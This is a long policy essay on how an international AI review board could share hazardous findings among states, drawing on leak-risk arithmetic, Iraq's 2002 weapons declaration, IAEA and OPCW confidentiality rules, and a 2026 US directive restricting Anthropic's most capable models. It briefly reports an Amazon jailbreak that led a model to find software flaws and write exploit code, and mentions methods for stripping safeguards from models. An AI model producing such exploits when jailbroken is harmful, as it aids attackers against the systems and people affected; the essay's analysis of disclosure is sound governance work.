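The first recipient adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a leak, and the thirty-sixth adds about 1, because by then the secret has an even chance of being out already. The formula therefore gives much more support for being strict about the first few recipients than about the fortieth.

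Suppose that giving the full method to one more state always prevents harm worth 1 per cent of the damage a leak would do. In percentages of that damage, sharing with two states brings a benefit of 2 against an expected loss of 4. Sharing with 35, the sort of compromise diplomats would probably reach, brings a benefit of 35 against an expected loss of 51, which is the worst result for any number of states. Sharing with all 193 brings a benefit of 193 against an expected loss of 98. By the formula alone, the best choices are therefore to tell nobody or to tell everybody.

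The case for sharing the full details with only a small circle depends on few recipients being able to use them. The manufacturer can do a great deal with the details and the board's reviewers can do something, but the hundredth government can do almost nothing more with them than with the summary. When another reader adds almost no benefit, even a small added risk is too much. Few recipients can use the details about the controllers, clearly, but more might be able to use a general method for stripping the safeguards from many models.

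### Where the simple model goes wrong

Some governments are more likely to leak than others. Suppose two careful governments each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking a finding, which makes the chance of a leak about 4 per cent. Adding a third government with a 20 per cent chance raises the total to 23 per cent, as much as adding eleven more careful governments would. The choice of recipients can therefore matter more than their number. However, nobody knows the real rates, and a board that tried to publish its estimates would face objections from its members.

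The model also leaves out time. If each government has a 2 per cent risk of leaking the secret over the six weeks the manufacturer needs for a patch, three governments holding it for a year run a combined risk of about 41 per cent. That is not much lower than the risk from 35 governments holding it for six weeks. A board that limits which governments have access, but does not limit how long restrictions last, controls only part of the risk.

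The laboratory that made the discovery may also leak it. If it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the finding to a thief or a talkative employee, sharing with fifteen governments raises the total risk from 30 to 48 per cent, an increase of 18 points rather than the 26 given by the simple model. The chance of independent rediscovery also reduces the risk that sharing adds. If there is an even chance that an outsider will find and publish the method before the patch is ready, each new recipient adds only half the risk the simple model suggests. Secrecy therefore helps least for findings that others are about to make, and a board should ask its reviewers how close others are before it debates who belongs on the list.

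Finally, defence reduces the damage a leak can do. Suppose four-fifths of operators disconnect their controllers because of the summary. A leak can then hurt only the remaining fifth, and showing the method to 35 governments carries about the same expected damage as showing it to five before the disconnections. This is a good reason to send the warning first and widen access to the method later, if anyone still needs it.

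With these corrections, the controller case is fairly easy to decide. Assume each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking. If the full method goes only to the manufacturer and the board's reviewers, counted as one recipient each, the risk of a leak is about 4 per cent. Adding the three capable states raises it to about 10 per cent. Telling them reveals little, but they have no repair to make, so they have no claim to the method on need-to-know grounds. The summary goes to a hundred governments, and there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will leak it, so the board should write it on the assumption that attackers will read it.

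### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

The best-documented attempt to give states different versions of one dangerous document was made in the UN Security Council. In November 2002 the Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes, and on 7 December Iraq handed over 11,807 pages. About 2,100 pages on nuclear work went to the IAEA in Vienna. The rest went to UNMOVIC, the UN body led by Hans Blix that inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

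The Security Council's fifteen members had agreed that inspectors would screen Iraq's declaration before any government saw it, but the agreement lasted only a weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* describes how several members, including the United States, pressed for copies of the nuclear documents, and how the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, resisted because he feared they would serve as a primer for other countries. Late on Sunday the Council's president for the month, Colombia's ambassador Alfonso Valdivieso, opened the declaration to members "with the expertise to assess the risk of proliferation", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration* reported. UN officials explained that only the five permanent members had that expertise. The United States took the declaration and copied it for Britain, France, Russia and China.

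According to PBS (2002), Valdivieso maintained that he had consulted the other members. Rizvi (2002), in *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report*, pointed out that the US Secretary of State had just announced a large increase in military aid to Colombia. Rizvi's report does not show that the aid and the decision were connected, but the timing made the decision look worse.

Officially, access depended on what a state could already do. All five permanent members of the Security Council already had nuclear weapons and would learn little from Iraq's attempts to build them. Access based on trust would have produced a different list. The Los Angeles Times reported a belief that Russia had given Baghdad intelligence about earlier inspections, and that a Russian diplomat had been seen that autumn handing an Iraqi colleague a confidential draft of the Council's resolution. Russia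 still received the full text, while Norway, which seems not to have been under suspicion, did not.

Blix and nearly 70 inspectors went through the text looking for what he called "cook books". The five could advise on cuts, but the inspectors had the final decision. The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, its briefing to the Council, lists what it took out of the nuclear volumes:

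- information on weapons technology and on turning nuclear material into a weapon;
- descriptions of Iraq's efforts to develop that technology, or sensitive equipment for making the material;
- anything that would work as a shopping list or a guide to where to buy.

The agency called its editing "minimal". The ten elected members received their copies on about 17 December, after each inspection body had edited its own part (UN News, *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members*, 2002). The copies ran to about 3,500 pages according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, and 3,000 according to RFE/RL (2002). They left out more than two-thirds of the declaration, but the inspectors probably didn't censor all of that. Blix had said that the main part was about 3,000 pages long and that translation was holding up the work, so much of the missing material may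 have been annexes that nobody had time to screen.

Syria returned its copy of Iraq's arms declaration, telling reporters it would take the whole text or nothing and would not be party to the Council's conclusions. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that Syria's ambassador attended the closed meeting of 19 December but took no part. Norway's foreign minister objected to treating some members as "B-nations", and Mexico was also unhappy. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said members mostly accepted the substance of the decision, but he thought "the approach, style and the form was wrong", according to The Irish Times' *Annan unhappy with handling of Iraq dossier*. Some members had wanted the Council to meet again before anyone changed what it had agreed. The United Nations' *Security Council Assesses Its Work for 2002* (2002)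 records that Mauritius asked for no distinction between groups of members at the Council's review of its year on 20 December. The summary of that speech doesn't mention the declaration, but the timing suggests Mauritius may have had it in mind.

The ten elected members suffered more from delay and from the kind of question they had to answer than from the cuts. The permanent members had a week's start, and the elected members had about two days with the text before the Council discussed it. At the meeting of 19 December, the American ambassador accused Iraq of "material omissions". A reader with an edited copy can't easily tell what Iraq left out from what the editors took out, so the ten had to rely on the inspectors or the permanent members for help with the point in dispute. Editors can partly avoid this problem by marking each cut with its length and the reason for it. Members of an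 AI board who receive a summary should get the same information about what was cut, especially if they have to vote on whether a laboratory's report is complete.

### What leaked

The inspectors had also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, Blix argued that if his staff revealed the names, no supplier would ever give them information again. His predecessor Rolf Ekeus had followed the same policy in the 1990s, when inspectors asked companies what they had sold and used the answers to trace front companies. Governments also had a self-interested reason to like the policy, since some of their own firms were on the list.

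*Die Tageszeitung*, a Berlin newspaper, published an account of Iraq's uncensored declaration just as the elected members were getting their edited copies. It listed 150 foreign companies, 80 of them German and 24 American. According to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*, nobody knew who was responsible, but it could have been Iraq, which had reason to embarrass Western governments. If so, giving the full text to fewer states would not have prevented the leak, because Iraq wrote the declaration. The press reports from that month describe no leak of weapon designs, which is mildly encouraging for levels of access. However, those reports cover only ten days, and a government that had passed on a design would probably not announce it.

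In 2006 the United States did worse than any of the ten. It had put documents captured in Iraq on a public website, and experts complained that they amounted to a manual for building an atomic bomb. Cornwell (2006) reported in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* that the IAEA was among those who protested, and that the documents covered firing circuits and the bomb's core. One intelligence official compared them to a road map that is useful "only if you have a car". The documents were not reported to be pages of the 2002 declaration, but they concerned the same programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* reports that officials had reviewed and cleared them before posting them. Members of Congress and the press had pushed for publication in the hope of proving that the war was justified. A state with unrivalled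 expertise can therefore still have a high leak rate when it has a political use for the material, and a board would be wrong to assume that expert states are safe readers.

### What inspectors keep from governments

The IAEA faced the same problem inside its own staff. Kelley took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and describes them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The agency's inspectors were good at accounting for nuclear material, but they mostly lacked knowledge of weapons, and in Iraq they needed a lot of outside help.

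When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in late 2003, it turned out to have drawings and instructions for a bomb, supplied from Pakistan. Member states agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two states with nuclear weapons, would handle the weapons question. The inspectors read the design and then searched for equipment that could have been used to make the bomb. States without nuclear weapons had to accept their word. Kelley notes that others wanted the inspections to look international rather than like the work of one or two hostile governments, which must have made this arrangement awkward. He also concludes that the handling of secrets has to improve to the standard of classified work.

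Limiting access to two cleared readers keeps the risk of leaks small, and the method suits an AI board well. The account that everyone else receives would be more convincing if both readers had to sign it and they came from states that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. They would be unlikely to agree on a false account unless it suited both.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, quoted in slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), forbids the agency to communicate what it learns in ordinary inspections to "any State, organization or person". The full clause lets the agency share information with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as the agency's job requires. It doesn't list details the Board may not see, so in practice the agency's staff must judge how much the governors need. Each June the Board gets a report with the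 agency's conclusions about states' compliance. A governor can learn from it whether a country's nuclear material is accounted for without learning how its enrichment plant is laid out.

The clause's stated purpose is to protect commercial secrets, but it also helps protect the inspected state's security, since a governor may represent a rival. Under the clause, designated and elected members of the Board get the same report. No clause can stop governments with large intelligence services from knowing more than the others.

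The OPCW assigns confidentiality levels to documents, not countries. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, calls for uniform classification criteria, protection for states that provide information, and a justified duration for secrecy. The OPCW (2008) rules set out the categories Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Even unclassified material stays within the organisation and its member states until someone clears it for release. The OPCW (2017) version of the confidentiality policy also covers what happens after a breach.

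The annex entitles every member to the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including their declarations. The Security Council did the opposite in 2002. The OPCW can share declarations because they mostly list quantities and locations of chemicals, which do not reveal how to make nerve gas. An AI board could write its reports the same way, with one part that every member may read and a sealed part that contains the technical instructions. It would have to resist moving embarrassing facts into the sealed part.

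### Originator control in practice

Originator control limited what inspectors in Iraq could see from the start. When the IAEA's team arrived in 1991, national governments held what little was known about hidden nuclear work, and the team received "sanitized versions", according to an IAEA article on the inspections. In 2002 experts were still asking whether the United States and Britain could share what they knew without exposing their informants. In 2003 American officials remained reluctant to let UN inspectors handle intelligence about weapons networks beyond Iraq.

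The rule gets governments to share information they would otherwise withhold, but it makes the recipient dependent on the supplier's choice of what to pass on. An inspector with a trimmed report can go to the place it names, but he can't tell whether the source was reliable or what the supplier left out. Iraq wanted to see all the evidence against it, and a former inspector said it thought it could then explain everything away.

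For an AI board, the supplier of a finding would usually be a laboratory or its home government. The board would be in the weakest position to ask for the supplier's consent after the finding arrives, when the supplier knows exactly what it has and how much a rival would want it. A treaty could settle this beforehand. Any state that submits a finding would agree to let whoever can repair the damage see the full method, and would keep its veto over access for everyone else. Some governments might then submit fewer findings, and the board would have to decide whether that was worse than slower repairs.

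### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

In all these arrangements, states with less access must rely on the honesty of states with more. Work on nuclear disarmament has produced a partial solution. A state without nuclear weapons may want to confirm that another state has dismantled a warhead, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it may not receive help with building one, and the nuclear state may not give any.

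At the 2005 NPT conference, the United Kingdom offered to work with other countries on verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Norway accepted, and their research began in 2007 (UK-Norway Initiative 2012). It was the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2011). They worked mainly on two techniques.

The first was managed access, in which the host decides where inspectors go and hides what they must not see. The UK government describes two exercises built around a treaty between two invented states, one of which had promised to dismantle a class of imaginary warhead. In the first exercise, Britain and Norway swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear state and the British playing the inspectors. A paper by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) makes it "incumbent on the inspectors not to gain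 proliferation-sensitive information".

The second technique was the information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and electronics compare the result with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only whether the container passes. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, this lets inspectors check whether a container holds an item covered by the treaty without learning anything sensitive. Both sides have to trust the device, because the host fears it reveals too much and the inspector fears the host has rigged it. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) records that confidence in the process became a separate line of research.

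The UK-Norway Initiative (2016) reported that the partners had made progress without transferring any dangerous information. This is their own assessment, but it is believable because the exercises used an imaginary warhead, which contained no secrets. For the same reason, the exercises are weaker evidence that the method would work on a real warhead, where the host would be far more nervous.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2014, brought many more countries into this work. According to NTI, members discuss past arms control agreements and exchange information on procedures and technology without breaching the NPT. Norway shared what it had learned with the British. A state can evidently learn to check a dangerous technology without being shown how to build it, which weakens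 the argument that only states able to build it can take part in decisions about it.

The same method could work for the controller. Suppose Kenya doubts that the flaw is real and suspects a plot to make it buy new equipment. It could send an engineer to the board's laboratory with a controller picked at random from a Kenyan waterworks. Staff would connect the controller to the altered model behind a screen, and the engineer would watch whether the valve opened. Because she brought the controller, she would know that nobody had prepared it for the test. She would have to leave it behind, since its memory might hold traces of the attack.

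Kenya could ask for further tests on other versions of the equipment, but the board should limit the number, because a visitor could work out a good deal about the attack from enough answers. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so twenty well-chosen tests can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰).

Such a demonstration would show Kenya whether the method works, but not how hard it is to copy or how soon someone else will find it. The length of any restriction depends on both. Unless a Kenyan had read the recipe, Kenya would have to rely for both answers on the people who had.

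## How access to the most capable AI models was restricted in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using the two most capable AI models made by Anthropic, an American company, and lifted the ban in stages over the next eighteen days. This is the closest real example of graded access among states, but the government acted alone and restricted the use of models, whereas a review board would have many members and restrict knowledge of findings. Use is also much easier to revoke, because Anthropic could switch off both models for every customer at once, while a government that had learned the controller recipe would still know it.

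Access to a model still affects what a government can learn. A government with a model that excels at finding software flaws might discover the controller flaw itself, while governments without one depend more on what others choose to tell them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations it had vetted so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 took part, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and none came from the European Union, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that a few countries,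 including the United Kingdom, could run their own tests of the model.

Anthropic's choice of partners roughly follows the rule that whoever can fix a flaw should get the full method. If Microsoft fixes a flaw, a ministry in Nairobi gets the fix with its next update. But the rule doesn't help with software that only one bank or one waterworks uses, and in most countries the owners of such software could not check it with Mythos.

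In early June the programme grew to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has safeguards against requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to organisations that already had the preview, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

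Until then the US government had only asked for cooperation. A presidential order of 2 June invited companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and to help it "select trusted partners" for early access, according to Scientific American. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days to 30, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House.

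### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

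Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

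The Amazon report was a hazardous finding, though probably a minor one, and officials handled it poorly. Only Anthropic could repair the safeguards, yet it said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), however, administration officials claimed that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, since a company might dismiss a warning and still not learn how the government had interpreted it.

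Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also write code to exploit one of these vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result holds, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

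Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may still have had concerns about the model that the department has not made public.

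Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the directive. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said a letter of this kind does not need their approval. One department could therefore cut off every foreign user with less review within government than a licence application normally gets.

### The legal grounds and the right of appeal

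Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter treated foreigners the same way regardless of their nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found a factual basis for the worry about foreign spies but no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide rule.

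It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the directive covered the models themselves, not any particular output. The department may therefore have been controlling access to answers that did not exist yet, and the bureau has said that such access is not a release.

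Anthropic could apply for individual licences and negotiate. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question the new use of export law (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Foreign governments could not get a hearing through any of these routes, so an ally that thought the order mistaken could only lobby Washington or Anthropic.

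### Whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The stated criterion was "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Every approved organisation was American, so a German engineer could use the model at a listed utility in Ohio but not at a utility in Hamburg.

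The government then lifted export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic confirmed this the same day. Some accounts, including a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, say that Mythos 5 remained restricted, but that is wrong about the law.

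The column is right about practice, however. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. Some restriction was Anthropic's own policy, because it had never meant to sell Mythos 5 openly. But its foreign partners had access before the order and were still waiting for it after the legal bar ended.

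The company had good reason to keep asking permission. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls, and Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Lutnick's public explanation also went beyond the jailbreak. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). For a company, proving alignment with a government's interests is much harder than showing that it has fixed a security flaw.

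### What the allies asked for

The order set off an immediate backlash in Europe. Politicians as far apart as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for AI under European control, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). At around the same time, G7 leaders had a working lunch at their summit in France with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Chatham House reports attempts at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme to give certain countries access to the most advanced models. It warns that this would increase other countries' fear of falling behind in cybersecurity.

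In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) collected the views of several governments and companies. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic and said the EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners included in the process so that all would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

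The EU wanted to use a particular model without giving up its own rules, whereas Sharaf wanted a share in setting the controls. A place on a list would meet the EU's demand but not Sharaf's, which is closer to a request for a decision-making seat. The UAE does not seem to have got one. In November the Commerce Department imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips for the country, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

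Allies also had little leverage. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure minerals and other inputs for AI, while Washington was still keeping its best models from them. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere told Axios that allies would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued beforehand that the alliance had to adapt to AI, and that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. But Stanciuc expected the official programme to include very little about who would get access. That may have suited Washington, because NATO members usually decide by consensus and it would have been awkward to defend a list drawn up by one member.

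### From company lists to government lists

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted in a similar way, but without a formal order. At the government's request, OpenAI released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

Later that month CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A reprint of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that it approves companies' releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the programme behind the change is called Gold Eagle and that the White House calls participation voluntary.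 But a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best products overnight would probably hesitate to refuse.

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The announcement came 90 days after the directive and more than three months after Anthropic first proposed the arrangement. The directive caused only part of the delay, because the two sides had also spent months arguing over the type and scope of access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that existed by the time of the announcement. It already had OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Sfrijan (2026) in *UE obține acces la Mythos 5*.

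Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the first testers of Mythos outside the United States, but it did not receive 5.1 either. ECO quotes a British government source who told the Financial Times that officials feared this was a sign of things to come. ECO describes the decision as Anthropic's own refusal, and no published order required it. Anthropic gave no comment when Bloomberg asked about European access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose to leave Britain out or expected Washington to object.

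| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | About 40 organisations, none from the EU, and a few governments' testers |
| Early June | Anthropic | Roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Commerce Department, by letter | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce Department, by a list | Approved American organisations and their foreign staff |
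| 1 July | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | The same American organisations |
| September | Anthropic, with the government's role unclear | For version 5.1, neither ENISA nor the British institute |

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a US rule that sorted countries into tiers of access to advanced chips. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule that formally abolished both the tiers and the control on weights, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new controls cover chips and rented computing power, not the use of a finished model. Many countries disliked the tiers, but under the old rule a government could look up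 its tier and argue for a better one.

### China's reported plans

China may restrict access to its own best models. According to reports cited in the Business Standard column, China's Ministry of Commerce had met with major technology companies to consider whether and how to limit exports of these models. Reuters reported that officials also wanted to limit who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. A few months earlier, legal scholars had discussed a law that could limit the most advanced systems to domestic release or keep them from the public altogether.

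These are second-hand reports of deliberations that may come to nothing. The columnist cannot tell whether the motive is security or economic nationalism, and it is probably a mix, but the effect on most other countries would be the same. Chinese companies have published many of their models for anyone to download, which gives states without American access an alternative. One of these models, Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. If Beijing stopped such releases, those states would depend on two governments' lists instead of one.

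### More partners or better channels

Chatham House and the security analyst Rebecca Hersman both blame the June episode on improvised decisions, but they recommend different remedies. Chatham House focuses on the countries left out. It advises middle powers, states with some influence but no leading AI companies, to cooperate regionally and with one another so that they can build AI with limited resources and prepare for a shared crisis. It also wants the UN to use its new scientific report on AI to build a public account of the risks, one that governments can trust. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an earlier Chatham House paper, also concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they cooperate.

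Cooperation of this kind would help states share warnings and test the models they can get, but it would not give them access to Mythos. Chatham House's better argument, addressed to Washington, is that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that everyone, including the United States, would need in a crisis.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to connect the US government and the leading AI companies through a permanent classified channel. Intelligence agencies would tell companies how hostile states and groups are trying to misuse their models. Companies would report suspicious user behaviour, with sensitive details removed. Staff from both sides with security clearances would work on the same data, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Hersman thinks existing bodies can't do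 this because they lack the legal powers, the classified computer systems and enough cleared staff.

Such a centre might have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic and CAISI could have examined the Amazon report together on the first day and checked whether other models could do the same. Hersman also says that government and companies cannot now judge information hazards properly, so her centre would do part of a review board's work for one country.

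But a better channel in Washington would do little for a waterworks in Kenya. It might even make sharing findings abroad harder, because a finding mixed with classified intelligence comes under originator control, which means the agency that supplied the intelligence must approve any further release. If the United States joined an international board, the fusion centre would be the natural place to prepare its submissions. Its staff would have to write a version without the intelligence from the start, because clearing a secret document for foreigners could take longer than writing the patch.

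### What a review board could take from the episode

The most useful product of the dispute may be a scoring scheme for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone can obtain it. No government had a standard like this in June. A board could use the scheme only after changing it. The first criterion would need a separate score for each kind of attacker, because the controller recipe adds nothing for the three capable states and a great deal for a criminal gang. The last criterion is unsuited to decisions about secrecy, because a jailbreak that everybody knows scores high as more urgent to fix, even though hiding it would achieve nothing.

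Anthropic could not apply the directive's ban on foreign nationals without shutting out everyone, so a board should not define access levels by nationality. The list of 26 June, which named organisations, was unfair to allies but workable. A board should name institutions too, and its list should cover later versions of whatever it shares. ENISA spent months obtaining a model that already had a successor. Similarly, a manufacturer with an early version of the controller attack could patch the wrong flaw.

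The episode offers no evidence about voting, because nobody voted. It does suggest how the United States, a likely founder of the draft treaty's Executive Council, behaves when it can act alone. The United States acted first and gave reasons later, and it restored access for its own organisations before any others. It also reversed itself within three weeks, which a council needing China's consent might not have managed. The episode doesn't test the calculations about leaks either, because customers used Mythos on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled and never held a copy.

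That last feature could make tests like the one suggested for Kenya easier to run. If a board hosted the altered model itself, a waterworks could submit details of its equipment instead of sending an engineer with a controller. The board could not safely leave hosting to a company, because the company's home government might order it to shut out foreign users, as Washington did in June.

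## Whether a board that works in secret can be legitimate

Anthropic obeyed the American directive of June 2026 because it faced criminal penalties if it refused, even though the letter did not explain the specific danger. An international review board would have no police or prosecutors. If it ordered a laboratory in Seoul to hold back a paper on the controller flaw, it would depend on the Korean government to enforce the order and on about a hundred other governments to tolerate it. Most of those governments could not read the paper to judge the order, so they would have to accept that the board had the right to decide.

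An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules for others, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane's essay on bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, starts from this distinction. A secretive board could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Because outsiders wouldn't know what it was withholding, they might trust a board for years while two great powers ran it for their own benefit, or distrust a board that was scrupulous.

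Buchanan and Keohane add that people subject to a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to comply, which hold whether or not a particular rule is good. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Governments can usually also see that a rule is sensible, which gives them a second reason to comply. A government that is not allowed to see the controller recipe has only content-independent reasons. A secret board therefore needs legitimacy more than an open one does and has fewer ways to show it.

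### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, fair and accountable.

Secrecy weakens participation. A hundred states may vote on the controller flaw, but states that see only a summary will be poorly informed if the summary is poor. Secrecy does less harm to procedure, because a board can publish its rules on voting, time limits and conflicts of interest without revealing the flaw.

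Results are the hardest thing for such a board to show. If nobody attacks a waterworks after a finding is restricted, the restriction may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have planned one. Failures, such as a leak or an attack on an operator the board never warned, are much easier to see, so a competent board's public record might consist mostly of its mistakes. A partial remedy is to count how often outsiders publish the same result while a restriction is in force. If that happened to most restricted findings, the board would be delaying their spread very little.

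In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the philosophers Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance mainly by its outcomes. They think this overlooks procedure, and that global governance of AI must meet at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate. Their objection is especially strong against a secret board because outsiders can barely observe its outcomes.

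### What Buchanan and Keohane require

Buchanan and Keohane set a lower bar than global democracy, because there is no worldwide public that debates common problems and no structure through which one could exercise control. They also argue that the consent of states is not enough. A government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state that would suffer badly outside the WTO hardly joins by choice. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of their standard, describes the same worry in the wider literature, where international institutions are said to have gained power faster than anyone has justified their right to govern, and consent alone is considered too little to justify it.

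The draft AI treaty relies heavily on consent. By this reasoning, a party that must disable its large chip clusters to leave is not really renewing its consent by staying. The treaty could not work without China's signature, but that signature would add little legitimacy if China's government lacks legitimacy at home. Still, Keohane later adapted the standard to situations with neither strong government nor genuine democratic publics, so he evidently thinks legitimacy is possible there.

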